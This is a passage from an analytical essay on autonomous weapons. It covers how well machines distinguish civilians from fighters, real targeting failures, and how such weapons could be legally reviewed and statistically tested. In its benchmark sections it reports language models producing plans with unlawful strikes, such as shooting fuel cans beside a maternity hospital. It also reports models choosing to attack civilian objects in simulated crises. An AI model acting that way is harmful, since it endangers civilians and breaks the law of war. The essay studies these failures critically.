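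General models can read a description of a situation, so researchers can test their grasp of the law more directly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, asked for a plan of action, and scored the plans with checklists written by military law experts. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92% of the legal constraints, while three small models, of the kind that could run on board a weapon, complied with between 31% and 38.5%. Compressing one of the small models to save memory reduced its score from 31% to 7.5%.

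Three of the tested models also did the scoring, so Li and colleagues checked five models' judgments of 27 such plans against the consensus of human experts. Without the checklists, the models agreed with the experts on 18 to 21 plans. The published percentages imply that the experts considered 13 plans lawful and 14 unlawful, and that the models missed four to six of the unlawful ones. With the checklists, the models agreed with the experts on 23 to 25 plans and missed one to three of the unlawful ones.

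This is encouraging, although a checklist written by legal experts naturally brings a model's judgments closer to theirs. The paper does not report how often the experts disagreed before they reached a consensus. A second lawyer might also have matched that consensus on only 21 plans, which would mean the best unaided model did as well as a lawyer. The ICRC and the United States disagree deeply about who is a target, so experts could well agree less often in cases about individual people.

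One scenario shows how hard such plans are to grade. Rebels, some of them child soldiers, have occupied a building beside a maternity hospital. Under DeepSeek-V3.2's plan, snipers could fire only at people operating a weapon that posed an imminent threat, not at someone merely carrying one. Li and colleagues called this rule "paralyzing". It was stricter than the law, which allows but does not require attacks on rebel fighters before they commit a hostile act. The same plan also directed the snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, which Li and colleagues thought would probably kill many people in the hospital, despite the model's stated commitment to protecting it.

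The scenario text identified the rebels, so the model did not have to. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports, the tactical quality of Claude's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, much as the Predator crew in Uruzgan did with the reports of children. Stronger models have come out since these tests in early 2026, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

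Two other experiments tested how models behave when they already know that a target is civilian. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three older models command countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to attack civilian objects. The average ranged from 0.9 such strikes per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for Llama 3.1. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a test in which most of the eight models refused more than 90% of 322 requests to help break the law of war. A model can evidently refuse an openly unlawful request and still choose an unlawful strike while pursuing a military goal.

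### Who is most likely to be misclassified?

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs of their faces. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The programs have improved since, but a weapon that used sex as a cue could make the same kind of error.

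Age can affect whether a system detects a person at all, which it must do before it can classify them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), a study of eight pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars, found that the share of children they missed was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults they missed. A weapon with that flaw could attack a fighter without detecting the child beside him, even if it didn't mistake children for fighters.

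*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used sets of images that were nearly identical except for the person's sex and skin colour. When shown a Black person in a ski mask, one model mentioned a gun that was not in the image. Another used the words "criminal" and "suspicious" only for the white man, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. These models are now old and the examples are too few to establish a rate, but they show that skin colour can change what a model reports about an otherwise similar scene, so testers need to vary it deliberately.

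Disabled people may move or respond in ways the developers did not anticipate. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, tested simulated self-driving systems with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The systems ran her over in the simulation, and after more training on images of people in wheelchairs, they did so with greater confidence. A system like ISOLATE would have a similar problem with a deaf man who does not respond to a loudspeaker, or with someone who cannot raise their hands because of a disability.

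The opposite problem arises when an army chooses a demographic trait as a cue. In some accounts of Lavender, the officer's brief check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The advocacy group Article 36 points out that the law of war forbids adverse distinction based on sex, and that treating people differently is especially hard to justify when it is based on a trait that, unlike military insignia, they cannot easily change.

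"Military-age male" is also a weak predictor. In the valley with 20 fighters among 1,000 adults, suppose half the adults are men of military age, including every fighter. Knowing that someone is a military-age man then raises the probability that he is a fighter from 2% to 4%. An army that counts every man it kills as a fighter will not see this weakness in its own records.

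## What failures are likely in use?

An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people even when its software recognises everything correctly. Its crew may have set it to look for the wrong thing, or its map may be years old. In most publicly known cases, faults like these mattered more than a misread image. The record is too small and too secret for anyone to calculate failure rates, so analysts have to judge how likely each failure is from how it happens and how often armies create the conditions for it.

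### A profile that names the wrong thing

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August the New York Times reported, citing Ukrainian officials and drone experts, that no one had been guiding the drone. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

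According to the Ukrainian account, summarised by Meduza (2026), an operator programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to this petrol station, and it kept to its course using stored images of the terrain. On the final approach, its software was then supposed to pick the exact target, probably a propane tank, from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise. Before it could do so, the drone hit a wall, exploded short of the target and scattered shrapnel, as CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) describes.

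The most serious fault was the choice of target, which people made before launch. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It can become a military objective, for instance if an army refuels there and destroying it would offer a definite advantage, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions any such use of this one. A profile for propane tanks cannot show whether a station is a military objective, because the tanks look the same whether soldiers or civilians buy the gas. Even if the station had been a lawful target, the attackers would have had to weigh the expected harm to customers and staff.

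There is no evidence that the recognition software made a mistake. It may never have selected a propane tank, since the drone exploded before reaching one. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station with people nearby, and more of them might have died.

The immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's failure to clear a building, a flight error that a human pilot can also make. *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, by the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But the operators also selected the petrol station, and anyone who sends explosives there can foresee that civilians may die, wherever exactly the drone hits.

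Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian forensics. Investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that about six flew together without transmitting radio signals. They found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module from the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images and code showing what the drone had learned to attack.

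The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need one either. Only the code indicates that the software was meant to choose a target. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the modules, which Nvidia confirmed were its own. However, Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The account is credible, but it comes from one side in the war, and outsiders have not examined the code.

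An autonomous weapon is almost certain to attack civilian objects if an army gives it the profile of an everyday object and sends it where civilians use such objects. Better recognition would not help, because the civilian objects also match the profile and the weapon would hit them more reliably. This failure is unlikely when the profile is of a warship or an air-defence radar. An army that tries to obey the law could still make a milder version of this mistake, for example by attacking "supply trucks" on a road that farmers also use.

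### No profile for protection

Ukraine may already have used a weapon with almost no restrictions on its targets. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told New Scientist about a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, switched to what he called "Terminator mode", and then searched for targets and attacked them without any link to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes his description: "Everything it sees will be killed."

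Nobody could watch the attacks, because the drones sent back no video. Operators inspected the area afterwards with human-piloted drones and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for all of this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy runs the manufacturer Aero Center, so he has an interest in making such weapons sound effective. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports his claim that the company took no part in the test but that he has first-hand knowledge of it. However, he was speaking at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, where a use of AI that his government officially forbids would be an odd thing to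 invent.

If his account is accurate, the drones must have had some profile for people and vehicles, but no way to recognise which people were protected. A medic, a man with his hands up and a wounded soldier would all have matched the profile for people. The only safeguard was the belief that everyone in the area was an enemy fighter.

That belief may have been correct when the first drone arrived, but the attack could make it wrong. Suppose one drone wounds three soldiers and two of them can no longer fight. The law now protects those two, but the next drone detects three people and attacks. This is likely with ten drones in the same small area.

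The inspection afterwards could not have revealed such a mistake. A photograph can show that a dead man was a soldier, but not whether he was surrendering or already wounded when the drone hit him. The reported results also leave most of the ten drones unaccounted for. If each one destroyed itself against a single target, two soldiers and a truck would account for only three. The others may have missed, crashed or found nothing, or they may have hit something that the inspection did not find.

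The risk to civilians from such a weapon depends almost entirely on whether any are in the area, but the risk to wounded and surrendering soldiers is high wherever there is fighting, because some soldiers will be wounded or will surrender. For the rule of distinction, the lack of exceptions for protected people matters more than whether the test was a first. Castellanos-Jankiewicz and others treat it mainly as the first time that machines killed people without human approval.

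### Conditions the software has not met before

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which an army uses it. It may come from weather, terrain, a new camera or an enemy who has changed vehicles. The software still produces an answer, because a classifier normally has to assign every input to one of its existing categories. Its accuracy at recognising vehicles can fall steeply, as the radar benchmarks and Maven's results in snow showed.

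Lower accuracy endangers civilians when the weapon mistakes unfamiliar civilian objects for targets. Suppose that in trials a weapon mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. On a road with 500 civilian vehicles a day, it would make about one such mistake every two days. If roof racks piled with refugees' belongings raised the rate to one in 50, it would make ten a day, even though its software and settings had not changed.

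As in the example, families load their cars and flee when the front moves, which is also when an army is most likely to launch weapons along the road. Military vehicles change during a war as armies lose vehicles, improvise armour and buy civilian trucks, so training images from the first year match the vehicles in use less well by the third.

Some distribution shift is almost certain in any long war. Whether it kills anyone depends on how the weapon responds to an unfamiliar scene. A system that detects the unfamiliarity and holds its fire will mostly fail to attack legitimate targets, whereas one that keeps reporting high confidence will attack. The American air-force program that reported high confidence while it was mostly wrong was the second kind. No public investigation seems to have traced a civilian death from an autonomous weapon to distribution shift, but an investigator would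 need to know what data the software had received, and armies rarely publish that.

### Deception and mimicry

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, retells a well-known example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA was developing a system to detect approaching people. For six days, its engineers improved the software while a group of marines walked around. On the seventh day, they put the detector in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight marines to reach it from a distance without being detected.

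All eight marines got past the software undetected. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, where bystanders could hear them giggling, and another walked up holding fir branches in front of him. A human guard would have noticed all of them immediately. The software missed them because it had learned what a walking person looks like, and none of the marines looked like that.

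Scharre heard the story from DARPA's Philip Root, and no data from the test have been published. The detector is also old, and today's general models would very probably recognise a man behind a branch. The test is still useful evidence of how people can defeat a detector. The marines did not know how the software worked, but they guessed that its developers had not thought of somersaults, and they beat it in one day.

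The marines caused false negatives, and ordinary camouflage does too. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because all of them are camouflaged. The law permits camouflage, decoys and other ruses. It forbids perfidy, which includes killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian or to surrender.

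Deception endangers civilians more directly when it causes false positives. A decoy that looks like a missile launcher draws attacks to wherever it stands, which may be near houses. Someone could also disguise a civilian object as a target so that a weapon destroys it, then blame the army that launched the weapon. Human pilots have bombed decoys too, but a pilot can become suspicious of a "launcher" that has not moved for a week, while a weapon that judges each view separately cannot detect that it has stayed still.

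An enemy that sees a weapon often enough to learn from it will certainly try to deceive it. Most attempts will aim to protect fighters and will only waste weapons. Deliberately provoking an attack on civilians is probably much rarer, though it would be difficult to prove afterwards.

### Information that has gone out of date

The worst recent case of mistaken targeting involved no autonomous weapon. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though other counts differ.

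The building once belonged to an Iranian naval base and may well have been a lawful target then. But a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

An American analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but the note made no difference. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, the analyst had entered it in a software tool with no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery and did not update the entry.

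Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, then worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the New York Times report that FlowingData (2026) quotes. American doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which staff test the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone ordered it for the school. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

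People approved the strike, but accounts differ on what AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former officials who blamed human analysts and a target list the military had built over decades. They thought AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search would have turned up the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

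Later reports gave software a larger role. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven, by then a much broader planning system, merged radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said that Maven had recommended the school site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

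These accounts are compatible if they describe different steps: people created the false record and failed to correct it, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved it. On that reading, the software did not cause the original mistake but made it easier to act on. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. However, staff had prepared many of those targets in advance. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November, so this reading may turn out to be wrong.

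Albergotti's sources are probably right that software could have caught the error, but the software already in use did not, perhaps simply because nobody had set it up to do so. According to a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

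Outdated information can lead an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong target in two ways. Its orders may refer to a place or a list, such as "vehicles inside this compound", and the compound may have changed hands. The information meant to protect people may also be old. A weapon that uses a map to avoid hospitals will not avoid one that moved into a school basement last week. By contrast, a weapon that homes in on radar signals depends much less on old records, because the radar has to be transmitting at the time of the attack.

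Outdated target files are among the most likely causes of failure. Every army has many of them, and they can cause a failure without any enemy action or technical fault. The white Toyota in Kabul shows that even fresh intelligence can mislead observers, but those observers had live video that might have corrected them. A weapon that attacks a location from a database has no live video unless somebody gives it a camera, and it also needs a way to detect that the entry may be wrong.

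### Operators who trust the machine too much

A supervisor can stop a weapon from acting on a mistake only if they notice it in time. The US Army's Patriot system, which uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles, shows how difficult this is. Its computer classifies each object on the radar, and the crew can either approve each launch or let the system fire by itself.

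During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado bomber returning to base and killed both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, an American pilot, in his F/A-18 fighter. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and damaged the radar without hurting anyone.

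The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report on the Tornado found several causes. The computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, rather than the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The battery also lacked its normal communications equipment, so the crew could not easily get a second opinion. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired. Their training had focused much more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms.

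Humans decided even less in the second case. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as it could.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The Army had designed this way of operating for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be fatal. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties with some 60 Patriot units deployed. The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

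These figures show the base-rate problem again. If there were two million such occasions, two shootdowns amount to an error rate of one in a million. Yet adding the two shootdowns to the task force's count gives eleven objects, of which two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. A crew member who knew only the first rate would have good reason to trust the computer, but the crew needed to know the second when the computer recommended a launch.

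John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. They have little to do for long periods and lose practice, and then they must understand an unusual situation within seconds. In his view, automation made the crews' job harder, because the computer handled the simple cases and left people with the confusing ones. He criticises the Army for training crews with routine drills, as though the job had become easier.

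Over-trust is therefore very likely in any system that usually works, and it may grow as the system improves. The officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets after about 20 seconds fit this pattern, as do the Central Command staff who expected Maven to find old data. But over-trust is not inevitable, since analysts abandoned the early version of Maven because it flagged so many things that were not there. People seem to adjust their trust to the errors they see, so the greatest danger comes from a system whose errors are rare or hidden.

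Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, similarly warned Albergotti that people may rely too much on machine output and cut short their own review. He also told the Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder reports, that nothing excuses a command for failing to verify its intelligence. That standard is much harder to meet when software delivers recommendations faster than staff can check them.

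### A thousand soldiers and a thousand copies

Soldiers mostly misjudge people independently of one another, for reasons such as tiredness, bad eyesight or the recent loss of a friend. Copies of the same software share every flaw, so their errors are correlated. If one copy mistakes a certain type of tractor for a rocket launcher, they all do.

Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong person on a given day. If their errors are independent, there will be about ten wrong attacks a day and almost never more than 20. Now suppose that 1,000 weapons run identical software in the same conditions, and that on 1% of days those conditions trigger a flaw that makes every weapon attack the wrong person. The average is still ten wrong attacks a day, but there are 1,000 on one day in 100 and none on the others.

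Real cases lie somewhere in between, because the weapons are in different places and don't all see the same thing. The spread of the daily total depends on how strongly the errors are correlated:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of weapons, p is the chance that each one errs, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of wrong attacks on a typical day is from the average. With 1,000 weapons and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation is about 3 if the errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, which makes a day with 50 or more wrong attacks quite possible.

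A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In the example with identical weapons, an army has about a 60% chance of seeing no wrong attacks in the first 50 days, whereas with 1,000 soldiers who err independently, it would see errors on the first day. Its commanders might reasonably conclude that the weapons are safer than soldiers and send out more of them.

Albergotti also notes that automation could produce deadly errors in large numbers. The Patriots are a mild real example. Their classification criteria came as standard software, so any battery in the theatre might have misclassified the Tornado in the same way.

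The comparison makes soldiers look somewhat better than they are, because they share training, orders and intelligence, and a false tip can mislead everyone who hears it. Shared software is also easier to correct once someone finds the flaw, since one update can fix every copy, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. How much this helps depends on how fast the army notices the flaw. If it takes a day, the damage in the example is already done. If the weapons attack in small numbers and somebody examines the results before launching more, the damage may be limited to a few people.

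Repeated checks by people are also weaker when their errors are correlated. At Minab, a second reviewer with the same seven-year-old image could hardly reach a different conclusion from the first. A human supervisor who sees only the software's label could hardly reach a different conclusion from the software.

### Errors that nobody sees

When a weapon operates without a communications link, often nobody learns about its errors. Armies want autonomy partly because the enemy can jam radio signals, and a drone that cannot receive orders usually cannot send video either. The drone then destroys itself in the attack. According to Small Wars Journal, such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it very hard to check whether they were lawful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further and says that nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted on a jammed mission, even afterwards.

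Survivors, wreckage and later reconnaissance flights can show what a drone hit, but seldom why. Investigators of the Uruzgan convoy attack could listen to what the drone crew had said and ask them what they had believed. If a drone has no link to an operator, investigators have nobody to ask about the last minute before impact.

Missing evidence also distorts the apparent error rate. Suppose an army makes 1,000 autonomous attacks, 50 of which hit protected people, but has usable video of only 200 attacks. If the errors are spread evenly across attacks with and without video, the army will find ten. An official who divides these ten by all 1,000 attacks will report an error rate of 1%, although the true rate is 5%.

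Dividing by the 200 observed attacks would give the right answer here only because the example assumes that jammed attacks are no worse than the others. In practice they are probably worse, because an operator with a working link might call off an attack when a child appears. Jamming removes both that chance and the video of the result, so the observed attacks are likely to be the better ones. Developers who use the recordings to improve their software will also have the least information about the attacks where it performed worst.

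Armies undercounted civilian deaths long before drones, partly for the same reasons, such as having no troops on the ground to look. Undercounting is nearly certain with unlinked weapons unless an army makes a particular effort to check, for instance by sending a reconnaissance drone after each attack, as the Ukrainians reportedly did in 2024. Such checks need aircraft and crews that a commander under pressure will be tempted to use for the next attack.

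Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case partly through luck. The drones came down in a city that the defenders controlled, some failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and the module was unencrypted. If its developers had encrypted it, investigators would have had only a camera, a cheap computer and the impact damage, and could not have determined what the drone was programmed to look for.

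## How could this ability be tested before a weapon is fielded?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, in what lawyers call a legal review, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no tests, creates no body to check the review's results, and does not require states to publish them. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but by most estimates only about 20 or fewer are known to hold regular reviews. Others may hold them in secret. The United States never joined, but it has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974.

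A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs to know what will trigger an attack, whereas one reviewing a rifle can mostly leave the choice of targets to the soldiers who will carry it. The ICRC therefore says that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain how the autonomous weapon will behave in its expected circumstances of use. This requires good test results. Two states could still reach different verdicts from the same results because they disagree about what the law requires.

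### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developers to show that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This applies however the military buys the weapon, so even a cheap drone bought outside a major programme must be tested.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that lawyers have finished their review. Supervised defences that fire only at objects, such as the Phalanx, normally do not need this approval.

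The directive contains no maximum error rate. Under it, the risk of unintended attacks must be low enough to be "acceptable", and an under secretary is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. Officials may have set such thresholds in secret, but an outsider cannot tell from the directive whether a weapon that attacks one in every 1,000 civilians it encounters would pass.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this exception when it revised the directive. A weapon must still be tested under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check whether the testing was done properly. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision had mainly turned a vague process into one that developers could follow. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, suspected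 that the revision was meant to encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026 the president ordered an update of the directive. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the update as a rewrite and links it to an earlier order that implied the department would reconsider its previous restraints. Some members of Congress want to write parts of the current version into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

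The military is in a hurry. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons is due to begin operating by October 2027.

Fewer people are available to check the tests. The Pentagon's operational test office, which is independent of the armed services, sets standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of the largest programmes. The directive on autonomous weapons gives it several other demanding jobs, including setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The public record does not show whether this has weakened tests of autonomous weapons.

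Another office, responsible for the safe use of AI across the department, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and four said they had not identified any operational risks in their project (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). The projects included target-recognition weapons (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*), but ten cases are too few to represent the department's 378 reported uses of AI.

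### Who supplies the right answers?

An army could test a small drone meant to attack only enemy fighters by flying it, with its weapon disabled, over role players acting out scenes on a training ground. The testers know who is a fighter because they wrote the script, but they still have to decide what the drone should have done.

| What the script says | What the camera shows | What the drone should do |
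|---|---|---|
| A fighter is aiming at a friendly patrol | A man pointing a rifle at soldiers | It may attack |
| A farmer is repairing an irrigation channel | A man digging | Hold fire |
| A civilian is burying a bomb | The same man, digging in the same way | Hold fire, unless it has other information |
| A civilian is assembling a bomb near where it will be used | A man at a workbench with wires and explosives | The ICRC and the United States disagree |

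The digging scenes show why testers need to record, for each scene, both the person's actual status and what a careful soldier could have concluded from the information the drone had. If the drone attacked both diggers, it would have been right about the bomber only by luck, but a test that recorded only the bomber's status would still count that attack as correct.

The testers need a legal ruling on the bomb-maker's case before they can score the drone. They could ask a panel of lawyers for one and give each lawyer the full script. But lawyers disagree and make mistakes, which limits how small an error rate the test can measure.

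Suppose each scene has a right answer and each lawyer finds it 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two lawyers will then agree on 82% of scenes, because both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. If one lawyer's answers serve as the answer key, a perfect drone will score 90% and a drone that is right 99% of the time will score 89.2%, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

Taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8% of scenes with three lawyers and 0.9% with five. The five-lawyer rate is still about nine times the 1 in 1,000 that an army might want to demonstrate. Getting the answer key's error rate below that would take nine lawyers, and only if their mistakes were independent. Lawyers who learned from the same manual will probably make some of the same mistakes.

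A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when most scenes have the same answer. Suppose two bored lawyers each label 5% of scenes "may attack" at random and the rest "hold fire". They will agree on 90.5% of scenes without having looked at any of them. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

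If real lawyers used the labels in the same proportions and agreed on 92% of scenes, their kappa would be only 0.16. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Anyone who publishes such a test should therefore report kappa as well as the percentage agreement.

More votes from lawyers won't settle whether the bomb-maker is a legitimate target, because the ICRC and the United States have different rules. The best solution is probably to measure the error rate on scenes where nearly all the lawyers agree, and report results on the disputed scenes separately under each reading of the law. A government must then choose which reading the weapon will follow. It could also program the weapon to hold fire in every disputed case, which would make the test easier to score but would rule out attacks on some targets that the government considers lawful.

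### Soldiers and software on the same footage

Comparing the drone with soldiers shows whether it is better than what the army already has. The fairest way to start is to give both the same recorded sensor data, background information and time to decide. Both should be able to answer "wait" as well as "attack" and "hold fire", because otherwise the test penalises whichever is better at recognising that it needs another look.

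Suppose there are 1,000 encounters, 900 with protected people and 100 with fighters, and the results are as follows:

| | Protected people attacked | Fighters missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 95.2% |
| Drone | 9 of 900 (1%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 94.1% |
| A weapon that never fires | 0 of 900 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 90.0% |

The soldiers had higher overall accuracy than the drone, although they attacked twice as many protected people. This difference would not show in a report that gave only accuracy, so testers need to report false positives and false negatives separately. They should also repeat the analysis at several firing thresholds. A stricter threshold might cut the drone's false positive rate to 0.5% but make it miss 70% of the fighters, and the army would have to decide whether such a weapon was still worth having.

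Even 900 protected people are too few to establish that the drone is safer. If the soldiers and the drone were equally good, a gap at least as large as 18 against 9 would still appear by chance about one time in twelve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 2% and 1%, testers would need about 2,300 encounters with protected people for the soldiers and the same number for the drone. Somewhat fewer would be enough if both saw the same scenes and tended to find the same ones difficult.

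Recorded footage also takes away some of a soldier's advantages, such as being able to shout, move to a better position or ask a colleague who knows the village. A second comparison should therefore be live, with the soldiers and the weapon each working as they would in war. The soldiers should be tired and under pressure if that is how they would fight, since both conditions affect human error rates.

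### How many trials are enough?

The army may also want proof that the drone's false positive rate is below some limit, such as 1 in 1,000. Suppose the drone meets n protected people and attacks none of them. If its true error rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

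(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The number 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean encounters, the army can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the army needs about 3,000. The classifier in the valley, which needed a false positive rate of about 0.2%, would have to classify civilians correctly in about 1,500 encounters without a mistake. Encounters with fighters don't count towards these totals, because they can reveal only false negatives.

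A weapon that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail such a test:

| True false positive rate | Chance of no errors in 3,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 95% |

The army can allow a few errors in the test, but it then needs more trials. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 4,700 encounters if it allows one error and about 6,300 if it allows two. It must choose the number of trials in advance, because testers who continue until the results look good will eventually pass weapons that should have failed.

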